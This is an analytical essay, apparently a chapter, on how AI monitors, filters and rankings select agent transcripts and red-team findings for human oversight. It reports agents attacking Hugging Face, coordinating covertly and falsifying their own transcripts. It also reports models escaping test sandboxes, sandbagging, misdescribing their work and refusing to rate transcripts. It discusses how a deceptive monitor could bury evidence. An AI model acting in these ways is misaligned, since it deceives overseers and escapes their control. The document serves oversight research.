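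The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. They had opened these documents, so an elusion test on the unread pile would not detect the errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have read. An overseer who recognises 80% of bad transcripts would wrongly clear three of the 15 bad ones in the top 200, and only a second reading could reveal that.

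A second AI can help find mistakes but cannot replace a random sample. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening methods all dropped the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and found two that deserved a full reading. The discarded records therefore included possible misses, but we can't estimate how many from these 13 because the AI chose them instead of drawing them at random.

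People outside an organisation may not be able to see such estimates. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 case in California, LinkedIn used aiR to decide which documents to hand over, and the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and error rates. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the court refused, partly because such requests require evidence of a specific deficiency. But an elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find a deficiency. LinkedIn had people check samples from each of aiR's categories, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that it had also used 25 keyword searches to discard documents before running aiR. Relevant documents missed by those searches would not appear in a sample of aiR's rejections.

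### Reserving places in a ranking for random items

A team can build the audit into the ranking by filling some places above the cutoff with random transcripts from below it. The rule of three and the weighting formula work as they do for a filter, because they depend on each transcript's chance of selection, not on how the software displays it. An overseer who follows tips or curiosity below the cutoff may find more bad transcripts, but those readings can't be used for an estimate because nobody knows each transcript's chance of being read.

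*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that random selection of this kind trains the software, provides an estimate of recall and gets some of the reviewing done. However, it leaves reviewers less time for the items most likely to matter.

Suppose that each week the overseer reads ranks 1 to 180 and 20 random transcripts from the other 9,820. Skipping ranks 181 to 200 misses 0.8 bad transcripts on average, and the random readings recover about 0.01, so expected recall falls from 60% to 57%. The team collects 300 random readings in 15 weeks and 1,040 in a year. If all 1,040 are clean, the rate of bad transcripts below rank 180 is under 0.29%, or about 28 a week. This limit is above the prevalence in the whole collection, and it applies only if the agents and the monitor have stayed much the same all year.

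The software should mix in the randomly selected transcripts without labelling them, so that reviewers do not rush them as radiologists may have rushed X-rays labelled normal. Random selection also gives every low-ranked transcript about a one in 500 chance of a proper reading, so even if an agent has learned to score just below the cutoff, its transcripts may still be reviewed.

Reviewing random transcripts from below the cutoff does little to improve the monitor's training data, however. In the running example, it would find a missed bad transcript about once every 85 weeks. A team that wants examples for retraining would find them faster just below the cutoff, where two of the next 200 transcripts are bad, but these would not teach the monitor about the kinds of sabotage it ranks lowest.

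## Selecting agent transcripts and alerts for human investigators

A company that monitors its AI agents selects transcripts in several steps, and it can miss misbehaviour at any of them. Software saves logs of what each agent read, reasoned and did. An AI monitor reads the logs and gives each transcript a severity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software raises an alert, which a person investigates or dismisses. The threshold makes the pipeline a filter, usually a lenient one because staff can still search the stored logs. If investigators take the alerts in order of severity, the pipeline also ranks them.

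### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described a pipeline of this kind for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the system had run for five months and checked tens of millions of trajectories, which are transcripts of agents' work. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming coherently. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

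If the total was 20 million, about one trajectory in 20,000 set off a moderate alert, or roughly seven a day. A small team can investigate that many carefully. But a company can get 1,000 alerts from almost any collection by adjusting the threshold, so the low number is weak evidence of how much misbehaviour fell below it.

OpenAI's evidence about how much the monitor misses is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some that nobody had reported. This evidence is stronger if there were more reports. If the monitor flagged all of 30 reported cases, its recall for cases of that kind would be at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If it flagged all of only five, the lower bound would be 55%.

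Employees also report only what they notice. They will probably complain about an agent that deletes the wrong folder, but may be happy with one that leaves a subtle flaw in a working program. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 60 times openly and 40 times in ways that look like ordinary work, and employees report six of the open cases. A monitor that flags all 60 open cases and none of the disguised ones passes the employee check, because it flags all six reported cases, yet it misses 40% of the misbehaviour. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but almost no evidence about whether it catches the disguised kind.

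OpenAI has since offered monitoring to customers who build agents with its models. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means that someone needs to review what the agent did, but does not establish that it did anything wrong. The monitor may flag a harmful action only after the agent has completed it. Alerts contain at most a category of concern, with no transcript, and OpenAI warns that they are not a complete history. Customers who want to check what the monitor did not flag must therefore keep their own logs.

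Anthropic changed its monitoring after some of its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August 2026, it added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

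### How many alerts are real

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

P × D / [P × D + (1 − P) × F]

where P is the prevalence of bad transcripts, D is the share of them that the monitor flags, and F is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and that the monitor flags 98% of the bad ones and 5% of the others. It raises 98 real alerts and 495 false ones, so about one alert in six is real.

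The table shows how this changes with prevalence and the false-positive rate. It holds detection at 98%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower detection. The last column assumes that each alert takes 12 minutes to read.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% | 119 |
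| 1% | 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% | 39 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 20 | 499 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 16% | 24 |

The third row has the same prevalence as the running example. The overseer has 40 hours, enough to read 200 of the 519 alerts. Reading 200 at random would turn up about eight bad transcripts. So even after a monitor has filtered the transcripts, it matters whether the software ranks the alerts by severity.

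OpenAI could not have run its monitor at a 5% false-positive rate, because 5% of 20 million trajectories is a million false alarms. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, so its false-positive rate at that level was at most 0.005%. A test at a 5% rate therefore doesn't measure how much a monitor would catch at a threshold a large company could use in practice.

Reviewers may also dismiss real alerts. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Reviewers dismissed some correct alerts as false positives, and models kept training in flawed environments for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, which may have contributed. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

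### Catching every case or estimating a rate

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had people label agent transcripts for misbehaviour. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used these transcripts to test AI auditors, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

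The sandbagging figure may not hold for real cases. Researchers made most of the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. For both kinds of misbehaviour, human labels were treated as the correct answers, so a harmful transcript that the labellers missed would count as harmless.

Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's original wording to keep the results comparable. A pipeline needs a rule for such refusals, because if software treats a missing score as zero, a refused transcript will rank among the safest.

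Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because the false alarms multiply as the threshold falls. They consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A simple correction shows why false alarms do less harm to an estimate:

prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

In the example with 1% prevalence, the monitor flags 5.93% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.93 recovers the 1% prevalence without anyone checking which alerts are real.

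But the correction requires an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the team believes the rate is 4.5% when it is 5%, the estimated prevalence is 1.5% instead of 1%. If the team believes it is 5.5%, the estimate is 0.5%. At a true prevalence of 0.2%, believing the rate is 5.5% would produce a negative estimate.

Changes in the number of alerts are also hard to interpret when misbehaviour is rare. If sabotage doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% of 10,000 transcripts in a week, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 19 more alerts, but chance alone typically moves the weekly total by about 22. Hall and Thompson's advice therefore suits common misbehaviour, such as reward hacking in some tests, better than rare sabotage, where investigators would also have to review many false alarms to find each case.

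### Selecting transcripts from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI gave them a wider selection of transcripts as the investigation went on.

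| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Share of the agents' activity | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Searches for signs of intrusion | Unknown at the time | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The same searches | About 30%, by a later estimate | Agents' reasoning clearer, but the extent of their coordination uncertain |
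| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | One search for any use of the main message board, which found 1,196 | Just over 90% | Large joint projects, with hundreds of agents taking part |

The first selection came from searches for terms such as Hugging Face's web address. Such searches probably favour agents that openly discussed the attack over those that helped organise the group beforehand. The later search used one simple rule, which made it easier to work out what the search would leave out.

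The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by checking them against a separate record, the message board. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for their relevance to the attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The selected transcripts therefore left out most of the agents' messages about the attack.

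On the third visit, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely author, but could not identify the author of the last one. One failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the collection, which supports the investigators' estimate that they had transcripts from the agents behind more than 95% of the board's activity.

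This test was convincing because the messages didn't depend on anyone's choice of transcripts. Reading more of the original 285 could not have revealed the gap. But agents that wrote many messages were more likely to appear in the sample, and agents that never used the board could not appear. The investigators and OpenAI found some communication elsewhere, which they believe was a small minority.

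The wider selection let the investigators correct some mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They could also match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct how the joint projects developed. They found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed. They eventually counted at least 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the collection. All the falsifications they found were small tests.

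The investigators also had more time and better tools by the third visit, so the wider selection does not explain all of the improvement. But some corrections clearly depended on it, because matching a message to its author requires the author's transcript. A ranking of the original 285 transcripts would have had the same gap as a filter, because the missing transcripts were never in the collection.

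### Excerpts and reports chosen by AI

AI also selected what the investigators read within each transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the computing credits the agents used, worth about $400,000.

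For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, the model went through every transcript, picked out the most relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts.

The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. Wijk and colleagues found the reports hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out. They had no time to take in much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps. Like the transcripts they summarised, the reports were too long to read, and they were not reliably ordered by importance.

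The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

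The sweep that found the 96 falsified transcripts missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, so 96 is too low. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but passing a check like this is less informative than failing it, because the monitor could still have missed other cases. A team can also use known cases to correct a count. If this sweep had found eight of ten known cases, for example, the true total would probably be nearer 120 than 96, provided the known cases were no easier to find than the rest.

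A sweep's result also depends on how the model interprets its instructions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions, which included some other ways of tampering with the test's scoring, gave about 50%. Estimating a rate therefore requires a fixed definition as well as known error rates.

Despite these problems, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Their experience suggests that people should spend some of their time reading original passages, even when reports are available. In an audit by Anthropic, an automated auditor exposed only one of three saboteur models. A person who read the highest-scored transcripts provided the evidence needed to catch the other two.

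### Transcripts that a first search missed

Anthropic had a similar problem in July 2026, when it used an AI agent to search for transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

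Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) with simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The staff also knew about these incidents when they designed the scan. In addition, Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models.

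Anthropic also reinterpreted the first three incidents after reading the transcripts more closely. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. The July scan had found the right transcripts in these cases, but Anthropic had relied too much on the models' own accounts of what happened.

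### Monitors that share an agent's blind spots

An agent's account of its work can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested an after-the-fact monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on three of the incidents. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers showed the monitor what the model did and saw without its reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

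Hiding the reasoning can also cause the monitor to miss harm. In another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because the model had written in its reasoning that it had caused harm. A team could score each transcript twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and investigate if either score is high. This would catch both incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.

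Using two different monitors involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each misses 20% of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, flagging every transcript that either monitor flags misses only 4% of sandbagging but wrongly flags almost 10% of harmless transcripts. If both monitors miss the same sandbagging, the combined miss rate is still 20%. Two models from one company may make similar errors because their training was similar, so the second may catch less additional sandbagging than it would if their errors were independent.

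A monitor might also be dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the Hugging Face incident, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. This makes findings that favour the agents harder to trust than findings that make them look worse. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, but a model that sympathised with those agents would have reported the same thing.

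Simple text searches avoid the problem, because no argument in a transcript can change whether it contains a particular phrase. The search for the message board's name and Anthropic's search for web addresses both had this advantage. But text searches find only what someone thought to search for, and an agent that knew the phrase could avoid using it.

### The value of leaving a transcript within reach

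A dishonest or mistaken monitor can hide a transcript by filtering it out, or bury it by ranking it near the bottom. A buried transcript stays in the list, but in a collection of 20 million a reader is extremely unlikely to come across it. An overseer who opened 10,000 transcripts a year at random, about as many as one person can read, would have a one in 2,000 chance of opening any particular one that year.

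Reading the transcripts just below the cutoff is a better way to find a monitor's honest mistakes, but a deceptive monitor can give a bad transcript the lowest score. Ranking therefore offers the least protection against deceptive monitors.

Reading transcripts at random works better when many agents misbehave together. If 700 of 50,000 agents took part in an attack, a random sample of 200 transcripts would include about three of theirs on average and would have a 94% chance of including at least one. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, and the chance of finding any of them in 200 random draws from 481 million transcripts is about one in 340,000. A random audit could therefore expose a large conspiracy that a monitor was hiding, but it would almost certainly miss a single agent acting alone.

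People found the missing transcripts by following leads that did not depend on the monitor's score. The METR and Redwood investigators traced messages back to their authors, and Anthropic's staff found the missed batch while preparing files for someone else. Investigators can follow such leads, like a colleague's tip in the running example, as easily with a searchable archive as with a ranking.

Keeping the monitor's scores for rejected transcripts is also useful. When investigators find a missed case, they can check how low the monitor scored it and look for similar transcripts with similar scores. A filter can store those scores as easily as a ranking can.

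Both designs depend on accurate logs. An investigator who reads a convincingly falsified transcript will see an agent doing ordinary work, wherever the transcript is ranked. To notice the falsification, the investigator would need a second record that the agent could not alter, such as network logs held on a separate system.

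## Choosing which red-team findings people examine

When a red team uses AI models to attack a system, it can collect thousands of apparent failures, far more than people can confirm. Some are false alarms, and many are the same flaw reached through slightly different wording. In a search for sabotage, 20 sabotaged tasks are 20 incidents, but 20 prompts that get the same password out of a chatbot are usually one flaw with one repair. Recall should therefore count distinct flaws, and a second example of a known flaw adds little to it. A red team can also rerun an attack, which an investigator of past incidents usually can't do.

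AI has sorted red-team findings for years. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Testers now hold long conversations with a model or give it simulated tools, and another AI judges the transcripts.

### From apparent failure to confirmed flaw

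| Stage | Question | Filter or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Validity check | Did the model fail, or was the test faulty? | Filter |
| Removal of duplicates | Does the team already know this flaw? | Filter |
| Severity score | How much harm could the flaw do? | Ranking, or a filter if only high scores go forward |
| Human confirmation | Does a person agree that the flaw is real? | Filter |

Faulty tests are common enough to justify a validity check. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an AI tool that looks for mistakes in tests used to grade agents. In one test, the instructions required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading program checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. BenchGuard found 12 faults in a set of 102 scientific tasks, and the tasks' creators confirmed all 12.

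BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence score below 0.3 and passes the rest to experts. A cutoff like this ignores severity. Suppose a critical flaw would do 100 units of harm and a minor one 5. A critical finding with a 25% chance of being real has an expected harm of 25, while a minor finding with a 90% chance has an expected harm of 4.5, yet the cutoff removes the critical one. Ranking by expected harm would put the critical finding first. Either method needs good probabilities, and Tu and colleagues warn that BenchGuard's confidence scores are not calibrated.

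A validity check can also discard real findings. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a Claude Haiku model both attacked AI agents and judged whether the attacks had worked. GPT-5.4 then judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed on 89.3%. But it found partial success in 11 of the 86 attempts that the Haiku model had called failures. GPT-5.4 found harm in 100 of the 178 attempts, so if GPT-5.4 was right, a filter based on the Haiku model's verdicts would have removed 11% of the harmful ones.

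Some findings may never get a score because the model judging them refuses to. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was rating the AI tester's conduct rather than the tested model's, but a model judging severity might refuse the same transcripts. Scores would then be missing for the subjects where an overlooked flaw could do the most harm.

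Severity scores depend on the judge. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 transcripts of coding agents and found that some models were consistently harsher than others. Switching to a harsher judge therefore puts more findings above a fixed threshold, and if several judges each score part of a list, the harsher judges' findings will rank too high.

Judges can disagree about the order too. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI judges scored the same audits for three kinds of misbehaviour. Two of them ordered the transcripts similarly, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The third judge's correlations with the other two were 0.60 to 0.73, so people who read only the top of the list could see different transcripts depending on which judge ranked them.

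Human confirmation is the last filter, and people can wrongly reject a finding at this stage. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher skimming test runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the marks looked like grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. If the researcher had stopped at the skim, they would have dismissed correct findings as false alarms, which teams have little reason to revisit.

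### An audit that AI conducts and judges

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates most of these steps. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An AI auditor then acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools. An AI judge scores the transcript for several kinds of misbehaviour, and the software highlights the most concerning transcripts. This is ranking because researchers can still search the other transcripts.

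Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a larger audit of this kind. It used about 2,100 scenarios and ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, which a judge scored on several dozen dimensions. A single investigation can contain dozens of conversations. Even at 12 minutes per investigation, one person would need about 820 hours to read all the investigations of one model.

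A team can rank transcripts by any of the judge's dozens of scores. It could read the top five on each of 40 dimensions, at most 200 transcripts in total, so that no kind of misbehaviour crowds out the rest. Some of that reading would be wasted, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, even those that have little to do with the transcript's subject.

Claude Mythos 5 was the judge in this audit and also one of the two auditors, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduces this risk by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. Neither arrangement helps with a failure that no scenario provokes, because that failure never enters the ranking. Anthropic lists gaps in its scenarios, including languages other than English and very long tasks. It also acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise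 with any feasible number of investigations.

The tested model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. A validity check that removed all these transcripts would discard almost half the audit, including any real failures they contain. Labelling them instead would let people take the problem into account.

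*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) compared AI judges with a person. An AI auditor continued each of 100 real coding sessions in three scenarios with three models, for a total of 900 audits. The scenarios tested whether an agent would override the protection on a locked file, use a colleague's login, or change files when the user had only asked a question.

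A person checked 30 audits without seeing the judges' verdicts, reached a decision on 28 and agreed with the judges on 25. In all three disagreements, which came from the scenario with questions, the agents had edited only comments or documents. The person did not count this as overstepping, although the written rule covered any file. By the person's standard, about 45% of the flags from that scenario's judge were wrong, but Lim and Neo kept the written rule and counted them as right. How the team defines a failure therefore greatly affects how many findings pass the validity check.

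The check provides weaker evidence about failures the judges missed. It estimated recall at 100% for all three judges, but the sample for each included only three ordinary audits that the judge had cleared, plus three borderline cases.

### When one flaw fills the reading budget

In Lim and Neo's audits, agents overrode the locked file's protection in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions, depending on the model, but used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6. The overrides made up about four fifths of everything the judges flagged. Ten flagged audits drawn at random would include about eight overrides and usually no use of the login.

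Ranking by severity can make the repetition worse. Suppose an AI tester reports 400 findings. Of these, 300 are variants of one flaw rated 9 out of 10 for severity, and the other 100 cover 20 other flaws rated 8, with five variants of each. Someone who reads the top 200 at 12 minutes each spends 40 hours on a single flaw and sees none of the other 20. Reading one example of each of the 21 flaws would take just over four hours.

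Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed for search results in 1998, is a rule for avoiding this repetition. It builds the list one item at a time and lowers an item's score if it resembles something already chosen. With severity in place of relevance, the score of finding i is

λ × severity(i) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity between i and any finding already on the list

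Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much severity counts compared with variety. At λ = 1, the rule ranks by severity alone.

The table applies the rule to five findings with λ = 0.5. Finding A has the highest severity and goes first.

| Finding | Severity | Similarity to A | Score once A is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent reveals a password | 0.95 | – | – |
| B: same leak, request reworded | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
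| C: same leak, through another tool | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D: agent deletes backups | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| E: agent falsely reports that tests passed | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

D comes second, with a score of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If E's similarity to D is also 0.1, E keeps its score of 0.25 and comes third, followed by B and C. A person with time for three findings now sees A, D and E instead of three versions of the password leak. All five findings are still on the list, so this remains a ranking.

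The order depends on λ, and at 0.9 it returns to A, B, C, D, E. The rule also assumes that the person needs to see only one example of each flaw. If the person rejects A because the password in it was fake, B might still contain a real one, but B stays near the bottom because it is similar to A. Software could correct this by recalculating the order after each verdict and ignoring similarity to rejected findings.

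### When a near-duplicate is a separate flaw

Finding C looks almost the same as A, but the password leaks through a different tool. Software that compares the wording of findings would probably merge them. Engineers would then fix the tool in A and close the case, leaving the leak in C unfixed. Ranking by maximal marginal relevance would put C last, where someone with time for only a few findings would also miss it, but a later reader could still find it.

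BenchGuard instead uses what Tu and colleagues call the one-fix test, which merges findings if a single repair would resolve them all. The test compares causes rather than wording, so it could keep A and C separate. But the AI has to predict what a repair would do, and it may be wrong.

A red team can check the prediction after engineers repair A. Software can rerun every attack that was merged with A and return any that still work to the list as new findings. This takes computing time but little human reading. The team must keep the merged findings to do this, so the filter that removes duplicates must be lenient.

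One repetition may not be enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If the attack in C works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the flaw. With ten independent runs, the chance that all ten will miss it is 11%. Engineers may also have blocked the exact wording of the attacks without removing the cause, so the software should try some new variants.

### Vulnerability reports as a live case

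Software maintainers face this problem on a very large scale. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 100,000 would be the most urgent. NIST's priority labels rank recorded flaws without removing any.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find vulnerabilities, shows where a pipeline can get stuck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, with figures from Anthropic's public records as of November 2, 2026.

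| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the ledger's findings that had reached maintainers were marked fixed. Garrity's share is lower, about 0.6%, because he compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. Those findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as everything the AI produced before any triage, so they include some that maintainers had not received. Even 4% is low, though Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create.

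Human review and repair are both bottlenecks. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and manually reviewed about 6,000. VulnCheck calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger gained 4,613 findings between early September and early November, but only 15 fixes. Faster review would therefore have lengthened the maintainers' queue unless they could also repair flaws faster.

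Findings may become duplicates while they wait for review. Over the same two months, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. A low-ranked finding can therefore lose its value before anyone reads it.

VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic's true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that are real, could reach 94.2% with so many duplicates. This is partly because Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The rate can therefore be correct but higher than the share of reports that tell maintainers about a new flaw they want to fix.

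In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the review against Anthropic's data and accepted only part of the criticism. Outsiders can measure only the work on open-source software. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers had exploited two of them, while about six would be expected at the general rate of 1.4%, but such small numbers are weak evidence that Anthropic's findings matter less than others.

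### How maintainers and bounty programmes control their intake

Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, a human security researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it, and Anthropic contacts a project before sending it a large number of findings. The review is a strict filter for maintainers, who never see the findings that Anthropic rejects or hasn't reviewed.

Some maintainers now choose to skip that filter. Anthropic's opt-in service, launched in October 2026, lets them request a scan and triage the results themselves. Poireault reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. These maintainers get findings sooner and can apply their own knowledge of the code, but they have to reject the false alarms themselves.

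That can be a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. About three quarters of the reports with a verdict were false alarms. This doesn't contradict the 94.2% rate, which covers findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and one project may not be typical. But it suggests how much sorting maintainers may have to do when reports arrive without that review.

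Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can make the reporter do more of the checking. Anthropic's programme generally requires a separate report for each vulnerability and pays nothing if the report is too vague for staff to reproduce it. These rules filter reports for validity but do not rank the ones that pass. They suit AI-generated findings because software can often attempt the reproduction before a person reads the report. However, this attempt may miss a real flaw that appears only occasionally, so the programme should keep reports it could not reproduce and retry them later.

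## Choosing which model outputs people check and rate

Besides having red teams look for failures, developers need people to judge a model's ordinary answers. Comparing answers to collect preferences for training a model is mostly a choice task, while checking answers before anyone relies on them is screening.

### How developers pick answers to compare

In preference training, a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, an AI that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard approach is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

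1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Drawing the two answers at random takes almost no effort. Showing raters only the answers that the current reward model scores highest spares them from reading bad ones. A developer can also pick pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, or for which several reward models give different predictions, in the hope that each rating will improve the model more.

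Some developers rank the answers for raters instead. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using reward models to rank the answers in advance as "initial guidance" for raters, and says this made the ratings more consistent. Ratings would also become more consistent if raters were anchored by the ranking they were shown, so consistency alone is not evidence that the ratings improved.

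### A flaw that high-scoring pairs hide

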